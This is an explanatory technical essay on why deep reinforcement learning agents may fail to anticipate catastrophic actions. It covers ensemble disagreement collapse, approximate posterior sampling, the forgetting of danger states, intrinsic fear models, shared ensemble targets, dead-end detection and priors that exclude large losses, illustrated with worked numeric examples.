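Kirsch's explanation starts from an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member is the average of 16 independent networks, the members vary about a quarter as much as single networks do, and this variation shrinks toward zero as the groups grow. A wide network may behave internally like such an average. To test this, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten smaller networks within it, chosen to differ as much as possible while still fitting the training data. They disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained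 ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that this result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Kirsch also speculatively suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all members would learn the same function. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 analysis by He and colleagues, in which infinitely wide members keep part of their different random starting functions and so still disagree away from the data.

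#### Networks that stop adapting

Reinforcement learning adds another cause, because the agent's uncertainty has to keep changing as it explores. In an experiment by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, an agent explored a U-shaped maze without rewards. A growing share of its networks' units became almost inactive, and it eventually stopped reaching new places. Uncertain places remained, but its networks could no longer follow the changing uncertainty signal. Regularly moving some of the weights part of the way towards fresh random values kept the agent exploring.

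### When the ranking survives

There is good evidence that ensembles often rank unfamiliar inputs correctly even when the scale of their uncertainty is wrong. The plain ensemble had the second-highest ratio in the ring test, and disagreement ranked the errors of Singh's robot model well. In Kirsch's experiment with digits and clothing, AUROC rose slightly as the networks widened, although disagreement was collapsing.

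But the ranking is not guaranteed. Kirsch cites a similar experiment on photographs of animals and vehicles in which wider networks became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. AUROC also declined slowly when Kirsch split 24 photograph classifiers into increasingly large groups. The reward models that Gleave and Irving studied ranked their errors poorly from the start.

An alarm that sounds when the spread exceeds a threshold only needs the spread to rank states correctly, provided someone can set the threshold using realistic examples and the spread doesn't shrink afterwards. An engineer can also multiply every spread by a constant fitted to held-out errors, as conformal methods do, but a constant fitted to familiar states may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

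A posterior sampler depends on the actual size of its uncertainty estimates. Suppose a familiar door is worth 0.5 and the average estimate for an unopened door is 0.6. With a spread of 10, the agent opens the unopened door about half the time. If the spread collapses to 0.01, it opens that door every time. If the average estimate were 0.4 instead, the collapsed agent would never open it. Collapse makes the agent follow its average estimate, whether that leads it to explore or to hold back, and where there are no data that estimate has little support.

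### Small errors that cause lasting regret

A close approximation of the exact posterior is not always a safe substitute for it. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved, in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, that an agent can sample from a distribution that always stays within a small fixed distance of the exact posterior and still lose reward at a constant rate forever.

How approximate posterior sampling fails depends on the measure of distance between the approximation and the exact posterior. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation can differ from the divergence in the opposite direction. Phan and colleagues analyse a family of measures that includes both.

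Suppose the exact posterior gives a probability near 1 that lever 1 is better than lever 2, and the approximation moves a twentieth of that probability to lever 2. The divergence of the exact posterior from the approximation is then at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, however close to 1 the probability gets. But the agent keeps pulling lever 2 at least 5% of the time. If lever 2 causes a loss of 100, the agent loses about 5 per step on average, long after its data have shown that lever 1 is better.

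Variational inference minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets an approximation leave out possibilities with little penalty. Suppose lever 1 is better, but the exact posterior gives this only a 10% probability. An approximation that ignores the possibility has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and an agent using it always pulls lever 2. If those pulls reveal nothing about which lever is better, the posterior stays at 10%, the divergence stays at 0.11, and the agent never finds out. In the example of the two doors, deleting the catastrophic hypothesis, which had a probability of 5%, would give a divergence of only about 0.05.

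Phan and colleagues also simulated two levers with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that wrongly favoured the worse one. Over 100 steps, an agent whose posterior spread was 4.5 times the correct value pulled the worse lever too often, and an agent whose spread was 0.3 times the correct value mostly committed to it. Both agents had more regret than one using exact posterior sampling.

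The theorems show only that some approximations with small errors fail. Phan and colleagues state that low regret remains possible, but that a small divergence alone does not ensure it. A developer who reports only the divergence has therefore not ruled out either failure.

When an approximation leaves out possibilities, the agent can regain good long-run performance by occasionally picking an action completely at random, even if the approximation error is large. The probability of a random choice falls towards zero, but slowly enough that these choices never stop for good. With a probability of 1/t at step t, for example, the agent would make about 14 random choices in its first million steps. Every action then gets tried again and again, so the exact posterior narrows around the truth, and an approximation that stays close to it must narrow too. Random choices don't help with approximations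 that keep some probability on a bad action.

The remedy works because the agent never rules out any action. This also means it will eventually take a catastrophic action if one is available.

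## Why estimates weaken near dangerous states

An agent that learns to avoid a dangerous action also stops collecting data about it. This does no harm if the agent keeps its estimates in a table, because the entry for that action stays as it was. But a neural network stores all its estimates in the same weights, and training keeps changing those weights to fit whatever data still arrive. The estimate for the dangerous action can then drift, and nothing corrects it until the agent takes that action again.

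### The forgetting cycle

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how this drift leads to repeated accidents. They call a state a danger state if the agent can reach a catastrophe from it within a few steps, and they assume that a good policy rarely or never visits such states. The cycle runs as follows:

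1. Early in training the agent has many accidents, so its replay buffer contains plenty of danger states.
2. The network learns low values for the actions that led to accidents, and the agent avoids them.
3. Safe transitions fill the buffer, and the danger states shrink to a tiny share of the training data.
4. Training on safe states keeps changing the weights, and the low values drift upwards.
5. The agent goes back to the danger states, has another accident and learns the lesson again.

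Suppose an agent had 100 accidents while learning, and the last five states before each one count as danger states. In a buffer of one million transitions, those 500 make up 0.05% of the data, so a training batch of 32 includes one about every 63 batches. After another million steps without an accident, the buffer contains none. If the agent keeps every transition forever, the share falls more slowly, but after ten million steps it is 0.005%, or one danger state every 625 batches, and still falling. Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty does not help either, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the transitions that carried it.

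Newer experiments show the same dependence on the buffer in tasks where nothing dangerous happens. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in a row, for 500,000 steps each. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, kept its earlier skills as long as its buffer of one million samples still held enough of the old ones. With a buffer that size, samples from the first task would start to disappear after step one million and be gone by step 1.5 million.

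A bigger buffer only partly solves the problem. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that small buffers caused high and unstable forgetting, but very large ones brought back outdated transitions and slowed learning. Intermediate sizes worked best. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) examined which experiences an agent should keep when it can't keep them all. Agents still forgot earlier tasks when they stored the most surprising or most rewarding experiences, but not when their stored experiences matched the overall distribution or covered as wide a range as possible. Matching the distribution would preserve very few danger states, so wide coverage seems better for rare dangers.

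In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) replaced the usual activation functions with ones whose gradients are zero or nearly zero for most inputs, so that training on one state changes the network's outputs for fewer other states. This reduced forgetting in agents that learn Q-functions. It would slow the drift in step 4, but it adds no data about dangerous states.

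### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each move changes it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each turn equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends.

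The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN with 128 hidden units learned a good policy quickly and stopped falling. With further training, it began always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. In all the safe data, higher positions are better, and once the falls are gone from the data, the network has no examples of where that pattern ends.

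In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 for every step it survives. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the track. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) found something similar on the same task, where ordinary agents with too small a replay memory never performed stably.

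These are toy problems with small networks, and a DQN can be unstable for reasons other than forgetting. Lipton and colleagues also found that sampling catastrophic states more often during training did no better than the plain DQN. If the agent failed only because catastrophes were rare in its training data, the extra sampling should have helped.

### A separate store of danger states

A second network, the fear model, did help. It estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the "fear radius". Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent puts the states from the last few steps into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. Both are separate from the DQN's replay buffer. The agent keeps every danger state, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of every training batch for the fear model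 comes from the danger buffer, however long ago the last catastrophe was.

The fear model then changes the Q-function's training target to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state and λ, the "fear factor", sets the size of the penalty. The only prior knowledge this requires is the ability to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. The agent therefore still has to suffer each kind of catastrophe at least once.

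In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole was harder. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, Lipton and colleagues found that the fear model's output was above zero for exactly the five moves before each failure, when the pole was already falling and no action could save it. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. They widened the radius to 20 for their main experiments. In general, they found that a fear model seems not to help when it covers only states from which catastrophe is already inevitable.

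They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, although a player who loses a life can start again. The agents with a fear model earned more reward in all three, but the effect on accidents was mixed:

| Game | Reward compared with a plain DQN | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | Similar rate |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Higher; the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed | Not the main difference |

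Freeway provides little evidence about forgetting, since the plain agent never learned the task. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent in Seaquest may have found a region where it could gain by trading lives for points. A penalty lowers the return from entering dangerous states, but an agent will still enter them if the reward is high enough.

The penalty can reduce ordinary performance, and Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states and the fear model is accurate, the agent loses at most λ · ε in average reward per step, where λ is the fear factor. At ε = 1%, the bound is 0.005 with the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games and 0.4 with the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker. With the factor of 40, the bound no longer limits the loss once ε exceeds 2.5%.

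The fear model's output is also not a calibrated probability, because half of its training data are danger states. Suppose 0.1% of the states the agent visits are danger states, and a particular state has a true danger probability of 1%. A model that learns perfectly from balanced batches would output about 91% for that state. This error is acceptable in a penalty that an engineer tunes anyway, but a posterior sampler would need to correct the number before using it.

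Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use much the same remedy for a simulated four-legged robot. They point out that falls become rarer as the robot improves, so a network that predicts falls will forget how they happen unless a fixed share of each training batch comes from a separate buffer of unsafe transitions. When they pushed the robot or disturbed its actions, the complete system kept it upright more often than a standard agent did. Their main comparisons test the complete system, so they do not show how much the separate buffer contributes.

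A danger buffer also covers only the actions the agent has tried. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose safety network learns from data collected by a cautious policy that may never grasp a bag on the table. The network later has to estimate whether dragging the bag is safe, though it has hardly ever trained on that action.

### Would an ensemble escape the cycle?

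Lipton and colleagues tested single networks. In bootstrapped DQN, all ensemble members train from one replay buffer, so they all lose access to danger states when the last such state leaves the buffer. This limits the protection an ensemble might get from its members forgetting at different times. Double-or-nothing masks make the problem slightly worse, because each member trains on only about half of the danger states in the buffer.

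Neither Lipton and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested whether ensembles forget dangers, so this is an inference. Once the data are gone, the members' estimates could drift apart, and their disagreement would rise, which is the right response to missing data. But the estimates could also drift together. In Adventure Seeker, every member would train on the same safe transitions, all of which indicate that further right is better, so all of them may learn to walk off the hill without disagreeing.

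Fixed prior functions would not prevent this forgetting. Each member's trained network learns to cancel its prior near dangerous states while data from them are available, but later training on other states can undo the cancellation. The members' original spread might then return, but it would be centered on whatever the networks now predict. The ensemble would no longer hold the information that these states caused a loss, which an exact posterior would retain.

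An ensemble may forget more gradually, however. If one member in ten starts returning to dangerous states, it causes accidents only in the episodes it controls, and the other members train on those accidents through the shared buffer. Accidents would then happen a few at a time, instead of in a burst as they do with a single agent.

The closest experimental evidence is about performance. Lin and colleagues tested whether larger replay buffers would help ensemble members that learn mostly from each other's data. Members had done worse than a single agent in three of four simulated robot tasks, and a larger buffer narrowed the gap in two of those three. In the Atari games they tried, the gap largely remained. Ju and colleagues used an ensemble to predict falls and still gave it a separate buffer of unsafe transitions.

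Value networks can disagree strongly even about rarely visited states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent that switches to a safety policy when its value estimates indicate danger. In a version of Cart-Pole, every mistake happened after the agent had switched, because it switched too late. In a typical failure, the value networks disagreed enormously just before the mistake, when the disagreement could no longer help. Its size suggests that the safety policy had trained very little on those states.

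### How doubt reaches an earlier choice

Even an agent that never forgot anything could become uncertain too late. To avoid a danger, it needs to be uncertain while it can still turn back, which may be many steps before the danger, in a state it knows well. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) distinguishes "myopic" uncertainty, which concerns only the immediate reward or next state, from value uncertainty, which includes everything that may happen afterwards. A familiar path towards an unexplored cliff has low myopic uncertainty, but its value uncertainty should be high.

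The usual training method can lose the second kind completely. Osband and colleagues prove this in the second lemma of their 2018 paper on randomized priors. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward and no discounting, so the two states must have the same value. The agent has a correct belief about state 2: its value Y has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The agent now trains its belief about state 1, a Gaussian X with mean m and standard deviation s, by minimizing the average squared difference between X and Y. If it draws X and Y independently, the average works out as

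E[(X − Y)²] = m² + s² + 10²

The first term is smallest when m = 0, which is right. The second is smallest when s = 0, which is wrong because it leaves the agent with no uncertainty about the value of state 1. The correct belief, with s = 10, has a loss of 200, while s = 0 has a loss of 100. More data and training therefore bring the agent closer to the wrong answer, s = 0.

The error arises even though the agent can represent the right answer and no neural network is involved. It occurs because squared error rewards a match in the average and penalizes any extra spread. Osband and colleagues say that most variational methods for reinforcement learning use this loss. They tested one of these methods, NoisyNet, which learns how much random noise to add to its weights, and it failed on large versions of the diver's grid even after tuning. They suggest training X to match the whole distribution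 of Y as a possible remedy, but they did not test it.

### Separate and shared targets

Ensembles can avoid the problem because their estimates for the two states need not be independent. In bootstrapped DQN, each member trains towards its own target, so its loss is zero when its estimates for the two states are equal. The spread across members at state 2 then reappears at state 1.

Many other algorithms compute one target for the whole ensemble, usually to make the estimates more conservative. Using the same two states as before, the table shows what four members learn about state 1 under each design.

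| | Estimate for state 2 | State 1, separate targets | State 1, shared average | State 1, shared lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −8 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −8 |
| Member 3 | −7 | −7 | 0 | −8 |
| Member 4 | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the shared average, the uncertainty disappears in one step. With the shared lowest estimate, the agent stays somewhat cautious because it now gives state 1 a low value, but the ensemble members all agree on that value. A posterior sampler would therefore draw the same value every time.

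*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyses shared targets in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The analysis assumes infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy. With shared targets, the variance between ensemble members stays the same in every round of updates. It depends only on how well the data cover a state and its neighbours, so the ensemble's uncertainty is in effect myopic and ignores what happens later.

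Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that shared targets can make value estimates optimistic instead of cautious. Each algorithm they analyzed lowers its value estimate by one standard deviation. Separate targets combine the uncertainty from all later states within each ensemble member before the spread across members is measured, so the penalty is never negative. Shared targets measure the spread at each state first and then add the results, using weights that depend on how the network generalizes from one state to another and can be negative. Suppose the uncertainties at two states are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5. The penalty with separate targets is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. With shared targets it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is a bonus for an uncertain action. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations with linear models, after excluding runs where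 learning could diverge, at least one penalty became a bonus.

In experiments, the gap between shared and separate targets was larger than the theory suggests. In maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, agents with shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 ensemble members. The agent with separate targets and 64 members scored 73 and 71 on the two datasets for the largest maze, where the best earlier method had scored 40 and 48. The shared-target and separate-target programs differ by two lines of code. The choice mattered less on simpler walking and running tasks. With four members, using the lowest estimate as a shared target did as well as separate targets, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. Separate heads on a shared trunk, the design bootstrapped DQN uses to reduce computation, also failed in the mazes under most settings.

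One smaller test shows uncertainty spreading from a gap in the data to earlier states. A point moves along a line from −1 to 1, always to the right in steps of 0.1, and the dataset has no observations between −0.33 and 0.33. A good estimate should be fairly certain to the right of the gap, because the point never returns to it. To the left it should be uncertain despite plentiful data, because the point still has to cross the gap. An ensemble of 64 small networks with separate targets showed this pattern, but the result depended on how the networks were scaled. Under the scaling theorists use to study infinitely wide networks, the ensemble's spread became very small as the networks grew wider, while under another scaling the pattern held at every width tested.

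Recent work still uses shared targets. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach that trains all ensemble members towards the average of their target networks and uses their disagreement as a penalty on the value. The penalty can propagate back to earlier states, but the disagreement cannot, because all members share the same target.

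Zanger and colleagues estimate value uncertainty without an ensemble, using one trained network and one fixed random network, g. They define a reward, g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′), for which g is exactly the right Q-function, and train the other network on it with ordinary Bellman updates. Wherever the data cover everything the policy will do later, the trained network can recover g. Suppose the policy passes through states 1, 2 and 3 in order, and the action it takes in state 3 is missing from the data. Training cannot reduce the error in state 3, and the updates carry that error back to the earlier states. With their discount factor of 0.7, an error of 1 in state 3 becomes 0.7 in state 2 and 0.49 in state 1. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble with independent members. In tests where an agent had to turn down tasks it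 could not perform, the method matched large ensembles.

### A corridor with an exit

These results concern a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the maximum in the Bellman target can remove a predicted loss before it reaches the choice that matters. This can happen in a three-step corridor with no discounting. At the entrance, the agent can leave with a reward of 0.5 or go in. At the second step, it can leave through a side door, also with 0.5, or go on. At the third step, both actions slide it down a slope into a room it has never seen. Member A values the room at −100 and member B values it at 1. At the second step, A's maximum is the side door's 0.5, so A values going in at 0.5 and its predicted loss does not affect the choice at the entrance.

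| | Member A | Member B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding into the room, step 3 | −100 | 1 | 101 |
| Going on, step 2 | −100 | 1 | 101 |
| Going in at the entrance, with a side door | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Going in at the entrance, without a side door | −100 | 1 | 101 |

Separate targets work correctly with or without the side door. With the door, member A's best action at the second step is to leave, so it values going in at 0.5, and the loss of 100 does not affect that estimate. Without the door, the agent commits itself by going in, so the estimate for going in includes the whole loss.

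Member A's estimate is correct only if the agent is certain to use the door. But the agents in the 2016 Atari experiments took a random action about 1% of the time. If this agent does the same, it misses the door in 0.5% of episodes. If A is right about the room, going in is worth 0.995 × 0.5 − 0.005 × 100, or slightly less than zero, so the agent should have left at the entrance. When the agent draws member B, it walks straight into the room. The two members' estimates differ by only 0.5 at the entrance.

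An ensemble member can also predict an escape that doesn't exist. Suppose the third step has a handrail that the agent has never tried to grab. Member A's value for sliding is still −100, but its value for grabbing the rail is a random draw from its prior, perhaps with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The draw is almost always larger, so the predicted loss disappears from the second step as well, even though the agent has no evidence that the rail would hold.

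Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use this property of the maximum to look for dead ends, states from which death is certain whatever the treatment, in intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Their reward is −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. They prove that the best achievable value of a treatment, with the sign reversed, is then the probability of death if all later care is ideal. The value is −1 for every treatment if and only if the patient is in a dead end. In the corridor, if member A is right about the room, the third step is a dead end and the second is not.

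Learned estimates tend to be too high, as Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge, which leads to missed dangers. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this in a simple navigation task, where the earlier method overestimated the safety of actions near the dead-end zone and raised a flag only when the agent was well inside it. The newer method uses the worst part of a distribution of outcomes to warn earlier.

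Another option is to judge a state by what the agent will actually do next instead of the best it could do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) compares the two. Under the best recovery policy, the expected cost is zero in every state that still has a safe way out, so the agent can explore all of these states. Under the agent's ordinary policy, some of them look like dead ends, especially where the agent has explored little. Warnings therefore come earlier, but some are false.

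Intrinsic fear makes a similar trade-off. Its penalty is outside the maximum, so going in at the entrance is penalized whenever the second step lies within the fear radius, whether or not there is a side door. This may partly explain why marking a zone of danger states worked when extra training on the catastrophes themselves did not. The right size for the zone has to be found by experiment. Ju and colleagues found that predicting falls 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best for their robot. Shorter horizons could miss failures that build up over several steps, while predictions 50 steps ahead were harder to learn and made the robot so cautious under unfamiliar conditions that it sometimes fell more often.

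## Whether a catastrophic hypothesis is represented at all

Member A's value of −100 for the unseen room in the corridor example was an assumption. An agent that has never had an accident may have no such member, and then even Bellman updates that work well have no predicted loss to propagate back to the entrance.

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

1. Does the agent's prior give a catastrophic hypothesis any probability?
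2. Does any current member hold such a hypothesis?
3. If a member holds one, does the agent act on it?

An agent whose prior leaves out catastrophe needs a different prior. If the prior includes catastrophe but no ensemble member happened to draw it, the agent needs more members. If a member does represent catastrophe and the agent enters the dangerous state anyway, the agent needs a different rule for choosing actions. Exact posterior sampling in the two-door example had only this last problem, because its prior gave the catastrophic hypothesis 5% probability and it still opened the door in 95% of episodes.

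### The argument

The case for thinking that a deep agent holds no catastrophic hypothesis before its first accident has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A member's estimate for an untried action comes from its training data or from its prior, where "prior" includes its random initial weights. Disagreement between members has the same two sources.
2. Before the first catastrophe, the data contain no catastrophic loss.
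3. The priors in common use give catastrophic values a negligible probability, or none at all.
4. So no member predicts a catastrophe.

The first premise is close to how Osband and colleagues described their own method in 2018. They said that where data are scarce, an ensemble member's prediction depends on its prior and on how its network generalizes. Generalization leaves a gap in the argument, because a network can extrapolate to values that never occurred in its data. The second premise is true almost by definition, at least for the first catastrophe of a given kind. The third is a claim about particular priors and can be checked with arithmetic.

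### How far down the usual priors reach

Suppose the prior for an untried action is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, as in the earlier worked example. A value of −100 is then ten standard deviations below the mean, and a draw falls that low about once in 10^23 tries. The largest grid in the diver problem has 7,200 pairs of cell and action. Even if 20 members each made an independent draw for every pair, the chance of any value below −100 would be about 1 in 10^18. The outputs of a small random network have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the true chance is higher but still tiny.

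A wider prior would solve this problem but create another. The table uses the same two doors, with the familiar one worth 0.5. The last column gives the average value a member assigns to an unvisited state with two untried actions, where each member's value is the larger of two draws.

| Prior standard deviation | Member values the unopened door at −100 or less | Member prefers the unopened door | Average value of an unvisited state |
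|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^−23 | 48.0% | 5.6 |
| 30 | 0.04% | 49.3% | 16.9 |
| 43 | 1% | 49.5% | 24.3 |
| 61 | 5% | 49.7% | 34.4 |
| 100 | 16% | 49.8% | 56.4 |

Widening the prior until 5% of members predict a catastrophe makes the agent slightly more willing to open the door and much more attracted to unvisited states. A symmetric prior makes large gains as likely as equally large losses, and an agent that picks the action that looks best pursues the predicted gains.

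The size of the loss a member predicts matters when the agent has to weigh it against a known gain. In a bare choice between the two doors, a member does not need to predict −100 to avoid the dangerous one. Any value below 0.5 is enough, and 52% of members predict one when the standard deviation is 10. But if the agent knows that the second door gives a reward of 30 on entry and then leads into a room it has never seen, a member refuses only if it values the room below −29.5. This happens in 0.16% of draws, so in an ensemble of 20 there is a 97% chance that no member refuses.

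#### Invented transitions without losses

The prior of Vashishtha's agent, DP-DQN, depends on the task. On RiverSwim, its invented rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a loss of 100 in one step is 100 standard deviations from the mean. On the diver's grid, and in a task where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the invented rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives losses zero probability in these two tasks because, by a standard lemma that Vashishtha cites, a Dirichlet process only produces distributions whose outcomes lie within the range of its base distribution.

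Every invented transition is also marked as continuing the episode. This agent therefore assigns zero probability, before it has data, to an action ending the episode, let alone permanently ending the agent's operation.

Real experience can add a loss that the prior lacks, because a loss that has occurred goes into the replay buffer and receives weight. In the car task, the prior is very wrong but does no harm. The real reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, so every invented reward is better than any real one. The agent still solved the task in about 17 episodes, because each step corrected the mistake and none did lasting damage.

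Vashishtha chose optimistic rewards, reasoning that an agent with a pessimistic prior never gathers the experience that would correct it. On a 10 by 10 diver's grid, an average invented reward of −1 kept the agent at the left edge, and its regret grew at a constant rate. Taking the largest of ten draws for each reward made a zero-mean prior work on the larger grid, but it also almost entirely removes the lower tail of the reward distribution. A single standard Gaussian draw is below −1 in 16% of cases, while the largest of ten is below −1 about once in 100 million.

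#### Clipped rewards

Reward clipping changes the data as well as the expectations. When rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, as in the original DQN and bootstrapped DQN, a disaster and the loss of one point both give a reward of −1.

Suppose a loss of 100 ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Clipping rewards at −1 makes the disaster worth −1, while losing one point at each of the next three steps is worth −2.97. An agent that had learned both values perfectly would choose the disaster. Even if every ensemble member has trained on the event, so that none of the three premises applies, no member represents it as catastrophic. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 would easily reach the clipped value of −1, but that value no longer distinguishes a catastrophe from a one-point loss.

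Dropout has its own version of the problem, since in the linear model it cannot produce a negative sample from a positive average.

The third premise therefore holds for the agents that researchers have built and tested. This results from the researchers' design choices, which all come from the theory of exploration, rather than from any inherent property of ensembles.

### Stochastic optimism

Proofs that these methods learn efficiently work by bounding their regret. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) splits an episode's regret into two parts. The first is the gap between the best achievable value and the value that the agent's sampled Q-function assigns to the starting state. This gap is zero or negative on average if the samples are optimistic enough. The second is the gap between the sampled value and what the agent actually earns, which shrinks as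 the estimates settle.

In 2017 Osband and colleagues gave "optimistic enough" an exact meaning. A random quantity X is stochastically optimistic with respect to Y if

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every convex increasing function u

A convex function curves upwards, so it gives extra weight to high outcomes. For example, max(x, 0) counts gains and ignores losses. Decision theorists use a related condition, second-order stochastic dominance, with concave functions instead. These give extra weight to low outcomes, as a cautious gambler would.

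In the two-door example, let Y be the exact belief about the unopened door, which is 1 with probability 95% and −100 with probability 5%. Let X be the belief that the door is certainly worth 1. X is never lower than Y, so it satisfies the condition for every function u. Deleting a catastrophic hypothesis in this way never violates the condition, but doubling its probability to 10% does, because the average of max(x, 0) drops from 0.95 to 0.90.

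Some later proofs require only a fixed probability of optimism. In *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019), the algorithm adds enough noise to its data that the estimated value of the starting state is optimistic with constant probability. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) proves a similar property for a related algorithm. One of the failures it lists to guard against is an agent grossly underestimating some states and so avoiding them. Near a real cliff, such a mistake might be useful, but regret analysis gives no reason to treat that case differently.

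Gaussian noise is symmetric, so it produces both low and high values, but the optimism step uses only the high ones. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) even considers an agent that takes the action with the highest value predicted by any of its members. Its argument gives this agent a better regret bound than an agent that follows a random member. With 20 members, the agent would open a dangerous door if one member predicted a high enough value for doing so, whatever the other 19 predicted.

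### Counting the members

Suppose the prior includes the catastrophic hypothesis and each of K ensemble members is an independent, faithful draw from the posterior. If the hypothesis has posterior probability q, the chance that no member represents it is (1 − q)^K.

| Probability of the hypothesis | None of 10 members holds it | None of 20 members holds it | Members needed for a 95% chance that at least one does |
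|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2,995 |

Bootstrapped DQN used ten ensemble members on Atari. Ensembles with prior functions used 20 on the Deep Sea grid, where adding more soon made little difference. Tuning an agent for ordinary performance therefore gives no reason to use hundreds of members.

The problem is worse with many possible dangers. If each of 100 unopened doors has an independent 1% chance of hiding a disaster, there is one disaster on average. With an ensemble of 20, about 18 doors will have at least one member predicting a disaster, and a door that really hides one has only an 18% chance of being among them. Even an agent that avoided every door flagged by any member would avoid mostly harmless doors and would usually fail to avoid a dangerous one.

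The missing members make little difference to a pure posterior sampler, though. With q = 5%, an average of 5% of members hold the hypothesis whatever the ensemble's size, so the agent has a 95% chance of opening the door in the first episode, the same as an exact sampler. If exactly one member in 20 predicts the disaster, the agent follows that member in one episode in 20 on average, when it keeps to the familiar door and learns nothing about the other. This delays the first opening by about 0.05 episodes on average. Whether any member predicts the disaster matters much more to an agent that consults all of them before it acts.

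The table is also a best case, because ensemble members are rarely faithful draws from the posterior. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) analyses an agent that fits each model to its own randomly perturbed copy of the data and follows a randomly chosen model at each step. In the linear case, the models are independent draws from the exact posterior if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. But this agent's models choose its actions, and Lu and Van Roy warn that this can skew the distribution. With neural networks, the collapse of disagreement described earlier would usually also make the members less varied than the table assumes.

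### Learning from similar dangers

The second premise is weaker if the agent has already had a related accident. Suppose it values an action as the sum of two weights, one that applies near an edge and one that applies on ice. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of 10, and the noise variance is 1. The agent goes over an edge on a dry day and loses 100, which moves its estimate of the edge weight to −99, with a standard deviation of about 1. Although the prior almost never produces values near −100, this one accident is enough for the agent to value an icy edge, which it has never been near, at −99 with a standard deviation of 10. Fewer than one ensemble member in a million would value it above −50.

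Warning signs can also lead an agent to predict a catastrophe, even if it has never had an accident. If the agent has lost 1 at a heat of 1 and 2 at a heat of 2, a linear model predicts a loss of about 100 at a heat of 100, with a standard deviation of about 45. Most ensemble members would predict something terrible although the worst reward in the data is −2, so the argument's conclusion is false for such an agent.

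How much this helps depends on the danger. After the fall, the same agent still values ice away from an edge at 0 with a standard deviation of 10, because the accident taught it nothing about ice. Generalization can also mislead an agent when a danger resembles something safe, as the edge did in Adventure Seeker. A network that has forgotten its accidents can't generalize from them.

So the argument is strongest for the first catastrophe of its kind, when no milder version came before it and the surroundings looked ordinary.

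### Priors written to include losses

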